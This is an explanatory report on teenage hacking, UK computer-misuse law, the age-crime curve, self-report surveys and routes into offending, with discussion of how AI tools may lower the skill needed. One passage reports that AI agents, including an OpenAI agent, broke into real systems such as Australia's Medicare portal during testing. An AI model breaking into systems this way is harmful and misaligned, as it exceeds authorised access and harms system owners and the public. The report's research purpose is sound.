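# Adolescent offenders and AI tools that lower the skill needed for harm

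## Youth offending, hacking tools and AI assistance: the background

Adolescent offenders are people aged about 10 to 19 who commit crimes. Some use computers to do so, and under-18s can make up a disproportionate share of suspects in hacking cases, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now explain to these teenagers how computers work, write programs for them and, increasingly, run those programs. Teenagers used to need either skill or a knowledgeable friend to do these things. Whether this help changes how many teenagers start offending, how far they go and how readily they stop is an empirical question. Understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of law, criminology and the history of hacking tools.

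### Two kinds of computer crime, and the law

*Cybercrime*, a guide from Britain's Crown Prosecution Service, divides computer crime into two kinds. Cyber-dependent crimes can be committed only with a computer, which is both the tool and the target. Examples are hacking into a computer and launching a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or connection with traffic so that it stops working. Cyber-enabled crimes are older kinds of offence, such as fraud or harassment, whose scale or reach computers increase.

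The National Crime Agency, which coordinates a UK programme to steer people away from hacking, gives an everyday example of a cyber-dependent crime. A girl who is losing an online game to a friend knocks the friend offline using a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks to people who could not carry them out themselves. A boy who uses social media to sell concert tickets he does not have commits a cyber-enabled crime, in this case fraud.

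The two can overlap. In another of the agency's examples, a pupil uses a teacher's tablet, opens a shopping account and buys things with the teacher's card, which is both unauthorised access and a kind of theft. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that hacking is often a step towards fraud or blackmail, and that prosecutors may then charge whichever offence carries the heavier sentence. Conviction figures for hacking therefore probably leave out a fair number of cases.

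The main UK law on cyber-dependent crime is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. It has five offences, listed here with their maximum prison terms:

- Section 1, unauthorised access: two years. Logging in to read a friend's messages is enough. The attempt need not succeed, but the person must know that they have no permission.
- Section 2, unauthorised access with intent to commit a further serious offence: five years.
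- Section 3, unauthorised acts that the person intends to impair a computer, or that they commit recklessly: ten years. This covers denial-of-service attacks, even when the disruption is temporary.
- Section 3ZA, unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for instance to the economy or to transport: 14 years, or life in the gravest cases.
- Section 3A, making, supplying or obtaining tools for most of these offences: two years. Possession alone is no crime, because the prosecution must prove what the person intended or believed.

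Some of the wording in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broad, though Parliament did not write it with AI in mind. The tools covered by section 3A include any program in electronic form, so attack code that a chatbot writes at a teenager's request would seem to count if the teenager means to use it. In section 3, doing an act includes causing an act to be done, which seems wide enough to cover someone who has software carry out the act.

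The government announced in May 2026 that it would rewrite the Act, though The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that no draft existed then. One proposal is a Cybercrime Risk Order, which would let authorities restrict a suspect's activities before any prosecution. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that the National Crime Agency expects these orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Its officers want them partly because serious crime prevention orders do not apply to under-18s. Their example is the 2024 attack on Transport for London, which caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. One of the two men jailed for it in July 2026 was 17 when police arrested him, and he then breached bail twice.

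Age also changes a court's aims. In England and Wales children can face prosecution from the age of 10, though the Ministry of Justice promised in *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026) to consider whether that threshold is still appropriate. Courts sentence defendants as juveniles if they are under 18 when found guilty, and must then have regard to preventing offending and to the child's welfare. Under the Sentencing Council's *Sentencing Children and Young People*, courts should normally hear the case in a youth court, use custody only as a last resort and avoid needless stigma. The council reasons that youthful offending is "often a phase which passes fairly rapidly".

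Many cases never reach a court. Diversion means dealing with a young suspect outside court, with or without a programme of support. Russell Webster, a writer on criminal justice, reports that the number of children receiving a caution or sentence fell from almost 107,000 in 2009/10 to 13,000 in 2024/25, partly because of more diversion. The usual worry about diversion is that officials may draw into a programme young people they would otherwise have left alone, which is known as net-widening.

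### The age-crime curve

Offending becomes more common from late childhood, peaks between 15 and 19 and declines in the early twenties. Criminologists call this pattern the age-crime curve, and it appears throughout Western populations, according to the National Institute of Justice's *From Youth Justice Involvement to Young Adult Offending* (2014), a US government summary of work by a group of criminologists. Violence peaks later than property crime, girls' offending peaks earlier than boys', and the curve is higher and wider for young men in the poorest neighbourhoods. The curve mostly reflects how many people offend at each age, not how often each person offends, so it describes populations better than individuals.

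Even among young people who have been through the justice system, 40 to 60 per cent stop offending by early adulthood. In the Pittsburgh Youth Study, 52 to 57 per cent of such young people kept offending up to age 25, but only 16 to 19 per cent did so in the next five years.

If a programme took in a hundred 17-year-olds after an arrest and did nothing useful for them, on these figures about half would still give up crime within a few years, and the organisers could truthfully report that half of their participants had stopped offending. The real bias is probably worse, because people tend to come to police attention during a bad spell, and bad spells often pass. The way to correct for this is to follow a comparison group of similar teenagers who did not get the programme over the same period.

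Multisystemic Therapy, an intensive programme for young offenders and their families, shows why a comparison group matters. In one long-term follow-up that the National Institute of Justice cites, 50 per cent of participants reoffended, compared with 81 per cent of the comparison group. These were evidently high-risk teenagers, and the programme looks rather good. Without the comparison group, it would have seemed to make little difference, because the age-crime curve would predict a reoffending rate of roughly 50 per cent with no programme.

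The British government's announcement *Youth justice overhaul to keep streets safer* reports that, by December 2024, 7 per cent of the children who had completed Turnaround, a scheme for children on the edge of the justice system, had gone on to receive a sentence or caution. The figure leaves out children who dropped out, and many of those who finished might never have received a sentence or caution anyway. It may well reflect good work, but without the rate for similar children outside the scheme, it is weak evidence of what Turnaround achieved.

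The same problem can make an intervention look bad. The Ministry of Justice argues against short custodial sentences partly because more than two-thirds of children reoffend within a year of leaving one. The ministry may be right about custody, but courts lock up the children with the most serious records, who would probably have reoffended at a high rate under any sentence. Such official figures usually count proven reoffending, meaning a new offence that the justice system records within a set period. They miss undetected offences, which could include a lot of hacking.

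It is less clear that hacking follows the same curve. *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a brief from the think tank New America, puts the average age at arrest in the United States at 19 for cybercrime and 37 for all crime. That would fit an early peak, but it could also mean that young hackers are easier to catch, since beginners leave more traces. *Developmental Criminology and the Crime Decline*, by Payne and Piquero, also repeats an older warning against comparing different age groups at a single moment. Today's 30-year-olds grew up with different technology from today's 15-year-olds, so a gap between them need not be an effect of age.

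### Four ideas about why people offend and stop

**Deterrence** is the prevention of crime through the expectation of capture and punishment. Criminologists distinguish between the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. In the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Now you see it, now you don’t*, the solicitor Laura Janes argues that the likelihood of getting caught matters much more than the severity of the sentence, especially for children, who are more impulsive and think less about consequences. Janes is arguing against deterrent sentences for children, but the Sentencing Council has moved the same way. It removed deterrence from its guideline for children in December 2020, and research it published in 2022 found no significant deterrent effect from harsher sentences. Deterrence remains a lawful aim when sentencing adults. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld a two-year sentence on an offender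 under 21 who had attacked university and police websites, and said that sentences for such crimes should contain a real element of deterrence. Complex computer crime is slow to punish, and the Transport for London investigation, for example, took nearly two years.

**Social learning** is the idea that people learn to offend from companions who show them how and reward them with approval. The National Institute of Justice reports that unstructured time with peers is associated with continued offending. New America, drawing on forum observation and conversations with people aged 18 to 30, describes something similar in gaming and chat groups, where newcomers do small favours and earn public praise. This evidence is hard to interpret because teenagers choose their friends. A boy who already wants to hack will look for hackers, so his friendships may be a result of his interest as much as a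 cause of it.

Labelling theory holds that the official response to crime can produce more of it. A teenager whom the courts treat as a criminal may start to think of themselves as one, and a record can shut them out of the jobs and courses that would have drawn them away from crime. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that formal processing may make some young adults worse, and the Ministry of Justice says that childhood records block people from education and work long after they have changed. Deterrence and labelling predict opposite effects from arresting a young hacker. Both effects could be real, and which is larger may differ between offenders.

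**Desistance** is the process of giving up offending. The National Institute of Justice reports strong evidence that marriage and a stable job encourage it in men. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violent offending rates tend to peak in late adolescence or early adulthood* adds better impulse control as a possible reason. ASU News' *Age and the decline in crime* describes a rival view, that such life changes do not explain the decline in offending with age at all. If stable work causes desistance, a career could be the most important thing offered by schemes that steer young hackers towards computer security. Many participants would have stopped without such a scheme, though, if people simply age out of crime.

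### Ready-made tools before AI

The skill attackers needed was falling long before chatbots existed. Early hackers often had to write their own tools, but once they shared them, people who could not have written such tools began to use them. The dismissive name for such a person, "script kiddie", dates from 1988. By 2000, a report for the US Department of Defense was warning that these immature attackers were often just as dangerous as others. The Anna Kournikova email virus of 2001 came from a ready-made kit. In 2006, the UK Parliament passed a law adding section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act because a market in hacking tools had developed.

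Booters further reduced the skill needed, since the customer did not even have to run a program. In one case described in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, a teenager, aged between 16 and 18 during the offending, created a denial-of-service program, used it himself on some occasions and sold it to others. The program's users, who did not need to understand how it worked, carried out 1.7 million attacks on well over half a million internet addresses and domain names. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years' detention to 21 months.

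Other criminals sell malicious software or expertise in much the same way, an arrangement known as crime as a service. The Crown Prosecution Service describes most cyber criminals as relatively unskilled people who rely on this marketplace. Such services predate widely available AI tools, although New America's brief presents them as a result of AI. One of the brief's examples, the teenage-led group Lapsus$, broke into Microsoft and Nvidia in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's public release.

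This history is the baseline for judging AI's effect. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with the other means available to them, and researchers try to measure it in experiments with novices. A chatbot probably adds very little for a teenager who only wants to knock a friend out of a game, because a booter already does that. Uplift could be larger for tasks that have no ready-made tool or service for sale.

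### What AI could add

The smallest thing AI adds is explanation. A chatbot will explain an error message to a beginner at any hour, in words the beginner understands. Forums used to do some of this, but they also exposed beginners to ridicule and recruiters. If chatbots replace forums, a curious teenager might learn faster but meet fewer criminals, and according to social learning theory, meeting fewer criminals would be protective. It is hard to predict which effect would matter more.

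A chatbot can also write or repair a program for a particular purpose, so using one is more like having a skilled friend than buying from a booter, which sells only denial-of-service attacks. Beginners still have to judge whether the program works, which they may not be able to do.

An AI agent may remove some of that obstacle, because it runs programs and carries out multi-step tasks itself. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports a series of cases in which leading models hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and the intrusion took months to come to light. These cases show that agents can break into real systems. They do not involve teenagers, and they do not show how much a 15-year-old could do with the agents on public sale. Defenders use the same abilities.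 British officials used AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems and had them patched.

AI companies try to limit harmful use through guardrails, meaning refusals, filters and account checks. Some also use age prediction, which estimates from behaviour or account data whether a user is a minor. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's control, so the maker's account checks and filters no longer apply.

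New America states in a brief that many youth offences already depend on AI tools, but its three leading cases, as described, involve no AI. In one, a young man used attack software from a public code-sharing site. The other two involve groups that relied on trickery, ordinary hacking and coordination. New America also acknowledges that there is little research on AI's role in cyber-dependent crime.

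### Kinds of evidence

Every kind of evidence about teenagers' use of AI in crime has limits. A conviction, for example, can prove that a teenager used AI in a crime, but not that such use is common or that the crime would have failed without AI.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys | How many teenagers admit to an offence, and what else do they have in common? | Respondents may lie or misunderstand the question |
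| Interviews and police files | How did particular offenders start and progress? | They cover only people who got caught or agreed to talk |
| Criminal cases | Has this happened, and how? | They give no rate |
| Experiments on novices | Do beginners do a task better with AI than without it? | Volunteers on a set task may differ from real offenders |
| Forum data | What do beginners ask for, share and say about AI? | Users boast, and private use of AI stays out of sight |
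| Field tests of deterrents | Do attacks fall after a warning or a takedown? | Attackers may move elsewhere |
| Cohort studies | How does the same group's offending change with age? | Several possible causes change at once |
| Randomised trials | Does a programme reduce reoffending? | Results for other young offenders may not hold for hackers |

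## What surveys say about how many young people offend, and why

Hacking rarely appears in police records on young people, so researchers usually measure how common it is by asking teenagers. The share who admit to some kind of computer crime ranges from about 1 per cent in one analysis to nearly half in another, and an Australian survey of online misbehaviour in general found 81 per cent. The researchers counted different things, and teenagers in these countries probably do not differ as much as the figures do.

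### The surveys and their rates

Much of the academic work rests on one dataset, the second International Self-Report Delinquency study. Between 2005 and 2007, pupils in 30 countries, most of them aged 12 to 15, filled in questionnaires in class. Lee and Holt (2020), in *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors*, analysed 51,059 of the responses. The questionnaire asked whether pupils had ever used a computer for "hacking" but did not define the word. About a quarter of those who said yes reported that someone had found out the last time they did it.

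Britain's Millennium Cohort Study follows children born at the start of the century. SiliconANGLE's *UK study finds that hacking is more popular among teens than sex* (2018) reports that, among 11,000 of them at age 14, more had hacked or tried to hack a computer in the past year than smoked regularly. Maras, Sweiry and Villadsen later used the cohort to study cyber offending between the ages of 14 and 17. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) uses their figure for persistent offending as a benchmark for a police programme.

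CC-DRIVER, an EU-funded project, surveyed 7,974 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries in the summer of 2021. The project's report, *European Youth Cybercrime, Online Harm and Online Risk Taking*, covers many kinds of online behaviour over the previous year. Half of the respondents also answered detailed questions about hacking, and Aiken and colleagues (2024) analysed those answers in *Intention to Hack?*. The questionnaire defined hacking as "the unauthorised access and use of computer systems" and gave getting into someone's social media account as an example.

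The two most recent surveys are Dutch and date from 2023. *Monitor zelfgerapporteerde jeugddelinquentie 2023* (Tollenaar, Beijers and van der Laan, 2024) surveyed 21,771 people aged 10 to 22, sampled from the population register. *Distinct group, distinct traits?* (Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2025) used answers from 1,223 members of a research panel aged 16 to 25, after excluding those who rushed through the survey. *Exploring the Role of Self-Control Across Distinct Patterns of Cyber-Deviance* (Whitten, Cale and colleagues, 2024) used a classroom survey of 1,793 pupils in Australia who started high school in 2018.

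| Source | Respondents | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bekkers and colleagues | Netherlands, 16 to 25 | Technical hacking, ever | 0.7% |
| Tollenaar and colleagues | Netherlands, 12 to 17 | Serious cyber offences, such as sending a virus, past year | under 1% |
| National Crime Agency, quoting Maras and colleagues | UK, 14 to 17 | Persistent cyber offending | 1.14% |
| SiliconANGLE | UK, 14 | Hacking or trying to, past year | 5% |
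| Tollenaar and colleagues | Netherlands, 12 to 17 | Any cyber-dependent offence, past year | 7% |
| Lee and Holt | 30 countries, mostly 12 to 15 | "Hacking", undefined, ever | 7.3% |
| Aiken and colleagues | Nine European countries, 16 to 19 | Unauthorised access, including to social media accounts | 16.3% |
| Bekkers and colleagues | Netherlands, 16 to 25 | Guessing or peeking at passwords, ever | 18.2% |
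| Whitten and colleagues | South Australia, first year of high school | Opening someone's account or device without permission, past year | 31.4% |
| *European Youth Cybercrime, Online Harm and Online Risk Taking* | Nine European countries, 16 to 19 | Any criminal behaviour online, past year | 47.8% |
| Whitten and colleagues | South Australia, first year of high school | Any of 29 kinds of online misbehaviour, past year | 80.7% |

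The 1.14 per cent figure counts only British teenagers who kept offending. It leaves out anyone who tried hacking at 14 and stopped, so it is not the share who hack. If it covers roughly the same behaviour as the 5 per cent figure for 14-year-olds, a little under a quarter of the 14-year-olds who hacked were still offending at 17. The rest had stopped or no longer admitted to it.

### Why the rates differ

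Bekkers and colleagues show most clearly how the hacking rate depends on the definition, because they asked the same people about simple and technical hacking separately. More than 18 per cent reported guessing or peeking at someone's password, while 0.7 per cent reported technical hacking. A survey that counted both as hacking would put the rate at nearly one in five, and a survey that asked only about technical hacking would put it below 1 per cent. Both would be counting offences, at least in Britain, where even reading a friend's messages without permission is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act.

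Fox and Holt (2021) explain in *Use of a Multitheoretic Model to Understand and Classify Juvenile Computer Hacking* that so few juveniles use malicious software or steal personal data that youth surveys often leave these acts out. The surveys ask about simpler acts, such as password guessing, instead. They also tend to treat pirating music and films as separate from hacking, since piracy takes so little skill.

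Surveys of online misbehaviour in general count a much wider range of behaviour. The 48 per cent in the CC-DRIVER survey covers any behaviour that could be a crime in some jurisdiction. The University of East London, which ran the survey, lists hate speech, fraud, money muling (letting criminals move money through one's bank account) and sharing intimate images without consent as examples. Only about one in ten respondents admitted to hacking. When the researchers added behaviour that was risky or harmful but not necessarily criminal, the total rose to 69 per cent.

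The Australian figure of 81 per cent rests on an even broader definition. The 29 items include listening to music "that you think you should have paid for" and having *seen* content that makes fun of somebody for being different. A 13-year-old who scrolled past one cruel joke in a year would be counted. This is a reasonable way to study what teenagers encounter online, but the figure is almost useless for estimating how many of them commit crimes.

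Rates also depend on the period a survey covers. CC-DRIVER produced two rates for hacking, the one in ten above and the 16.3 per cent that Aiken and colleagues report. The lower rate covers a single year, while the higher one comes from a question with no time limit, which may explain most of the gap. Rates from the Netherlands seem to differ for a similar reason. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, cites research by the country's Safer Internet Centre in which one in six 12- to 17-year-olds had at some point committed a cyber offence, "consciously or unconsciously", rising to a third at ages 16 and 17. The national survey's rate of 7 per cent for the same age group covers only the past year.

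The Dutch national survey probably gives the best single estimate of how many young people offend. Researchers drew the sample from the population register, not from people who had signed up to answer questionnaires for rewards, and reweighted the answers to match the population. The survey estimates that about one minor in fourteen commits a computer offence in a given year, and fewer than one in a hundred commits a serious one. But only 27 per cent of those invited took part, and young people with police contacts were among the least likely to reply.

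It is hard to say whether more young people are offending. Aiken and colleagues found more hacking than an earlier study had, and suggest that the pandemic may have increased it, though they note that their anonymous online survey could have drawn franker answers. *Self-reported offending* (2021), by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, WODC, found that a smaller share of young people reported committing a cybercrime in 2020 than in 2015, but 2020 was too early to show the pandemic's full effects. WODC then changed its method, so its 2023 results cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

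### Careless answers and rare offenders

Random answers can inflate survey estimates of rare offences, and this error can be as large as the undercount usually expected from people hiding what they did. Aiken and colleagues offered five answers to their hacking question, from "never" to "very often". If 3 per cent of an online panel ticked boxes at random to collect their reward, 40 per cent of those people would choose one of the top two answers. That would add 1.2 percentage points to the share of teenagers recorded as hacking often or very often, which was only 2.0 per cent. The researchers took precautions against automated and repeat entries, but nobody knows how many respondents answered at random, and a small number would be enough to make the estimate unreliable.

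The figures for money muling give some reason to worry about this. One in eight CC-DRIVER respondents said they had done it, compared with 1.2 per cent of the young Dutch people whom Bekkers and colleagues surveyed two years later. The Netherlands was one of the nine CC-DRIVER countries, and Bekkers and colleagues asked about respondents' whole lives, which should have made their figure higher. Some of this tenfold gap must come from wording or careless answers.

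A general survey will include hardly any serious offenders. If one young person in 10,000 were capable of an attack like the one on Transport for London, a sample of 21,771 would include about two. Tollenaar and colleagues suppress any result based on fewer than ten people, so these respondents would not appear in the published tables even if they answered truthfully. Surveys can therefore describe the large group who log in to other people's accounts, but they mostly miss the people who do the most damage.

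### Who is more likely to hack

Low self-control, meaning a tendency to act on impulse when an opportunity comes up, is the most studied risk factor. *Decoding how kids get into hacking* (Brooks, 2019) summarises an analysis by the criminologist Thomas Holt and colleagues of responses from about 50,000 teenagers around the world. Low self-control predicted hacking in both sexes. Friends mattered more for girls, especially friends who shoplifted or committed other petty crimes. For boys, hacking was associated with time spent watching television or playing computer games and, according to *Meet the Students Who Might Hack Your Schools* (Klein, 2019), with drug use and having their own computer or smartphone.

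The importance of self-control is less certain. Whitten and colleagues sorted pupils in Australia into four groups by the kinds of online misbehaviour they reported. The pupils who mostly abstained had the most self-control, but after the researchers allowed for offline offending, device use and other differences, the gap between them and the other groups shrank to a small 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations. Self-control also did not distinguish one kind of online misbehaviour from another.

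Savka (2025), in *Primary drivers for teenagers’ illegal hacking, as evidenced by criminological literature*, reviewed ten studies published since 2020, eight of which approached hacking through self-control. Half of the ten used the same international dataset from 2005 to 2007, so the studies' agreement on self-control is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data. One team that applied machine learning to that dataset ranked self-control as a minor factor.

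Offending is linked to having delinquent friends in almost every survey. In the Dutch national survey, having such friends was among the strongest correlates of all kinds of serious delinquency, alongside antisocial attitudes, low self-control and telling parents little. Bekkers and colleagues found that young people who had committed cyber-dependent crimes had more delinquent friends than non-offenders and more online contacts who approved of cybercrime, though hackers may choose such friends rather than be influenced by them.

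Parents may matter more than this literature usually suggests. Aiken and colleagues tested a standard psychological model in which people act on their intentions, and intentions depend on attitudes, what other people seem to approve of and how capable a person feels. With the other measures held equal, teenagers who were one standard deviation higher in the belief that their parents would tolerate hacking were 0.32 standard deviations higher in intention to hack. The equivalent figure for friends was 0.13. Intention was the best predictor of having hacked.

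This is less informative than it sounds, because the teenagers reported their intentions, their parents' views and their past hacking in one sitting. Someone who already hacks will naturally say that they intend to, and may persuade themselves that their parents would not mind. Nearly all the findings on risk factors have this weakness, because they come from surveys that questioned people once. The Millennium Cohort provides better evidence because it questioned the same people repeatedly. Bekkers and colleagues cite the analysis by Maras and colleagues as linking cyber offending to hours spent online and, more surprisingly, to offline leisure activities, perhaps because active teenagers meet more people who might encourage them to offend. Even repeated questioning only establishes which came first, and a third factor could still cause both the activity and the offending.

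The evidence on gaming is mixed. Holt's team found a link between gaming and offending for boys, but the international questionnaire, as Lee and Holt describe it, combined television, games and online chat in a single item, so the link may not be due to games. Hammond, in *Cyber Choices*, quotes a 2024 National Crime Agency report in which one in five children aged 10 to 16 had done something illegal online, rising to one in four among gamers. That difference is modest, and may partly reflect that boys both play and offend more. For cyber-dependent crime, Bekkers and colleagues found that non-offenders spent more time on games than offenders did. Many young hackers could begin in gaming, but gaming is so common that it would still be nearly useless for identifying them.

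Offline offending predicts online offending more consistently. Whitten and colleagues found that 80 per cent of pupils who reported many kinds of online misbehaviour had also stolen, fought, damaged property, drunk alcohol or taken drugs in the past year, compared with 19 per cent of those who mostly abstained from it. In the CC-DRIVER data, offline offending was associated with hacking even after Aiken's team controlled for intentions and attitudes.

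### What surveys say about motives

Surveys reveal little about motives, largely because they measure traits and circumstances and seldom include questions about why young people did something. All ten studies in Savka's review are of this kind. Savka groups their explanations under headings such as impulsiveness, attractive opportunities and the need for acceptance, but these are the researchers' interpretations of statistical patterns. None of the ten considered money as a motive, so the absence of findings about it does not show that teenagers hack for fun.

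The studies that Savka cites as background reach different conclusions about motives. One found that intrinsic motives were the main difference between online and offline offenders. Another found that money and revenge were the most common motives across types of hacker. Savka notes that such studies concentrate on experienced, successful hackers, so they may do little to explain why a 14-year-old first tries hacking.

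### Distinct offenders or ordinary delinquents

Criminologists disagree about whether young hackers are a distinct type of offender or much like other delinquents. Holt takes the second view, telling Klein that hacking "may not be as unique as it's often thought to be". Aiken and colleagues also see little sharp division between offline and online crime, and infer a general taste for risky and criminal behaviour. Their results do not fit this inference well, because risk-seeking did not directly predict hacking once the model included the other measures.

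Bekkers and colleagues argue that young people who commit cyber-dependent crimes are a distinct group. Those in their sample had more self-control than either non-offenders or people who had committed only traditional crimes, which the researchers attribute to the patience and effort that technical offences take. They also lived in better-off neighbourhoods, and 24 per cent had worked in information technology, against about 4 per cent in each of the other groups. Young people who had committed financial crimes online looked much more like traditional offenders.

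This result is fragile. The cyber-dependent group had 46 members after weighting, of whom 28 had defaced a website and only nine had done any technical hacking. The statistical model used about 25 predictors. A common rule of thumb calls for ten cases per predictor in the smallest group, and this model had fewer than two. It also held delinquent friends and drug problems constant, both of which tend to accompany low self-control. The result therefore applies to young people who are alike in those respects, and does not quite show that hackers in general are more disciplined.

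The Dutch national survey offers firmer evidence because it is much larger. Minors with earlier police contacts were twice as likely as others to report violence, three times as likely to report property crime and nine times as likely to report selling drugs. Tollenaar and colleagues found no difference between the two groups for cyber offences, which suggests that young hackers differ from ordinary delinquents. Minors from the richest households were also more likely to report a cyber offence than those from the poorest.

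However, most of these cyber offences were minor, and the typical one among 10- and 11-year-olds was logging in to someone's account without permission. The young people responsible may be ordinary teenagers rather than a special type or ordinary delinquents. Fox and Holt also reject the idea of a single type. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by characteristics that occur together, on more than 60,000 juveniles and found three subtypes of hacker with different risk factors. According to Savka, emotional trauma was prominent in about 15 per cent of the hackers.

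Much of the disagreement, like the spread in the rates, probably arises because researchers count different offences. They find impulsive teenagers when they count password guessing and patient ones when they look for technical offences. Holt told Klein that children with little self-control may hack but not be very good at it, while patient ones could manage something more complicated.

### AI and the survey evidence

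All of these surveys ended by August 2023, and most took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rates above don't separate offences committed with AI from other offences, although researchers have since surveyed pupils about sexual deepfakes. The figures are best read as a baseline from before capable AI tools were widely available.

If technical hacking is rare because it demands patience, an AI system that does the tedious parts could open it to the much larger group of impulsive teenagers who now stop at guessing passwords. Confidence could also matter. In the model that Aiken and colleagues tested, teenagers who felt more capable of hacking were more likely to have done it, with a combined coefficient, direct and through intention, of about 0.2. If that relationship is causal and AI makes teenagers feel more capable, hacking would increase, though probably not dramatically.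 Both conditions are uncertain, and the first could be wrong because hacking may itself make teenagers feel capable.

The Dutch survey is the most promising way to find out, because its designers moved it online partly so they could repeat it more often. If the wording stays the same, a rise in the share of minors who report serious offences would be worth taking seriously, because the share starts below 1 per cent. Researchers would also need to ask a direct, narrowly worded question about AI. Otherwise, a teenager who had a chatbot explain how passwords work and one who had an AI agent break into a school network could both truthfully say that they had used AI to hack.

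## What interviews and police files show about how young hackers develop

Interviews and police files can show how a boy who guesses a friend's password at 12 comes to sell stolen data at 19, though only for small and unusual groups of people. Most surveys collect answers from each teenager only once, so they cannot trace this change over time.

The most detailed accounts come from two sets of interviews. Leukfeldt and Bekkers (2026) spoke to 22 criminal hackers from the Netherlands and the UK. Police had caught 15 of them, and the other seven identified themselves as criminal hackers. For *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024), Martineau, Spiridon and Aiken interviewed ten men aged 18 to 55 from Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet Union. Martineau found them most effectively by joining hacker forums and posting there for months.

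Britain's National Crime Agency has also published two assessments. *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) relies heavily on debriefs, in which officers ask offenders how they started, though the agency warns that it had few of them. *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) adds case files, including those of a sample of 188 people who came to the attention of the agency's cybercrime unit between 2017 and 2020.

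All four sources describe roughly the same path. A child takes to computers early, plays and alters games, learns from videos and forums, breaks the law almost incidentally and sometimes goes on to do it for money. But the sources are not fully independent. Martineau and colleagues wrote their questions after reviewing the earlier research and based their pathway on the agency's, so some agreement was likely.

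### Early interest and time alone

Nine of the ten men Martineau and colleagues interviewed were interested in computers before they were 12, and most had started using one between the ages of 4 and 8. At this stage they learned only to find their way around a machine, though one could write basic programs at 8. A relative taught one or two of them. The rest mostly taught themselves, and some ended up teaching their parents. A feeling of mastery kept them going, which one described as "the power to control it and bend it to your will".

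Many of them also had reasons to prefer computers to people. Most had seen violence as children, and relatives had physically or sexually abused four of them. Four talked about bullying at school, and all ten reported some form of anxiety. Seven did badly at school, including several who found the work easy. Their parents generally thought computers were harmless. One man's parents let him use their computer for two or three hours a night, and he later spent 18 to 20 hours a day online.

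A sample of ten men with no comparison group cannot show that unhappy childhoods lead to hacking, because many anxious, bored children spend their evenings on computers and never hack anything. Larger samples do offer some support. Martineau and colleagues cite the Millennium Cohort analysis by Maras and colleagues, which linked cyber offending to domestic violence between parents.

Leukfeldt and Bekkers list parental oversight among the influences on offending. In a survey reported in *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, young people whose parents set stricter rules did less technical hacking, and those who were home alone used technical tools more. Neither factor was related to misusing access to other people's accounts. This may be because technical offences take many unsupervised hours to learn, while guessing a password takes a minute. Alternatively, the children who accept strict rules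 might have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Autism comes up often in the police files. The National Crime Agency found that about 17 per cent of the people referred to it between 2017 and 2020 had an autism diagnosis or said they had autistic traits, compared with diagnosis rates of 1 to 2 per cent in the general population. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure includes people without a diagnosis. The agency says the figures do not establish a link between autism and cybercrime, and suggests the reason may be that autistic people are more likely to take up computing.

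### Games, cheats and booters

Two routes lead from gaming to hacking, and one teaches much more than the other. The first is changing the games. All ten of Martineau's interviewees had played video games, and most had gone on to modify them or write cheats, which are programs that give a player an unfair advantage. This teaches real programming, and some games companies supply tools for modifying their games. Players learn from other players. According to ITPro's *Why young hackers turn to crime (it's not for money)*, the 2017 assessment found that many hackers had started on websites for game cheats and modifications. They do it to win, or to get into a game they could not afford or were not allowed to use.

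In the second route, as the National Crime Agency describes it, an opponent in an online game uses a booter to knock a child offline. The child, who is sometimes still at primary school, looks up how the opponent did it, tries a booter and then uses it for revenge or to win. Teenagers follow a similar route after someone they know takes over their social media account. Children who follow this route learn little except that such things are for sale.

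Gaming alone cannot be enough to lead someone into hacking. The agency estimates that girls and women make up 40 per cent of UK gamers but under 1 per cent of the people referred to its cybercrime prevention programme. It does not know why, though it mentions that many gaming forums are hostile to women. The referral figure probably understates how many girls hack, because it counts only those whom officials notice. Martineau and colleagues tried and failed to recruit women, and learned from forum discussions that women there tend to conceal their sex.

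### Videos, forums and chat groups

Leukfeldt and Bekkers found two main trajectories among their interviewees. Some met other hackers through gaming communities, while others explored computers in relative social isolation. Curiosity drove both groups, and young people picked up their skills from YouTube, Google and forums.

The National Crime Agency reports that young offenders often learn to use attack tools from video sites before they talk to anyone on a forum. In social learning theory, companions both teach the behavior and approve of it, but many young hackers seem to learn first from strangers on video and get approval later.

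Forums then teach more specialised techniques and provide an audience. The agency notes that the same website often hosts both gaming and hacking discussions, so a teenager can meet criminals without looking for them. One of Martineau's interviewees said of sharing information that "the more you gave, the more you got back". Another described paying for lessons and hoping the teacher was not a swindler. Many forums also give members a reputation score, which shows their status much as a game does. This recognition mattered a great deal to men who had been lonely or bullied at school. One recalled feeling like a magician whom people respected.

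The agency says the most sophisticated forums are exclusively in Russian, which keeps out most young people in the UK. AI translation may have weakened that barrier since 2022, and chatbots could shorten the earlier stage, when they learn from videos.

It is less clear how solitary young hackers are. In the Cyber Security Coalition's interview *Unmasking the offender*, Bekkers says that hackers are not "stereotypical loners" and that their social networks strongly influence them. This seems to conflict with the isolated trajectory in his own study. A likely explanation is that some hackers learn alone but few move into crime without others, since Bekkers also says that young people make that move when they enter deviant online circles and get encouragement there.

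Martineau and colleagues cite a Dutch study of friendship networks in which people who committed cyber-dependent crimes did not choose their friends on the basis of shared delinquency.

### From the first offence to paid work

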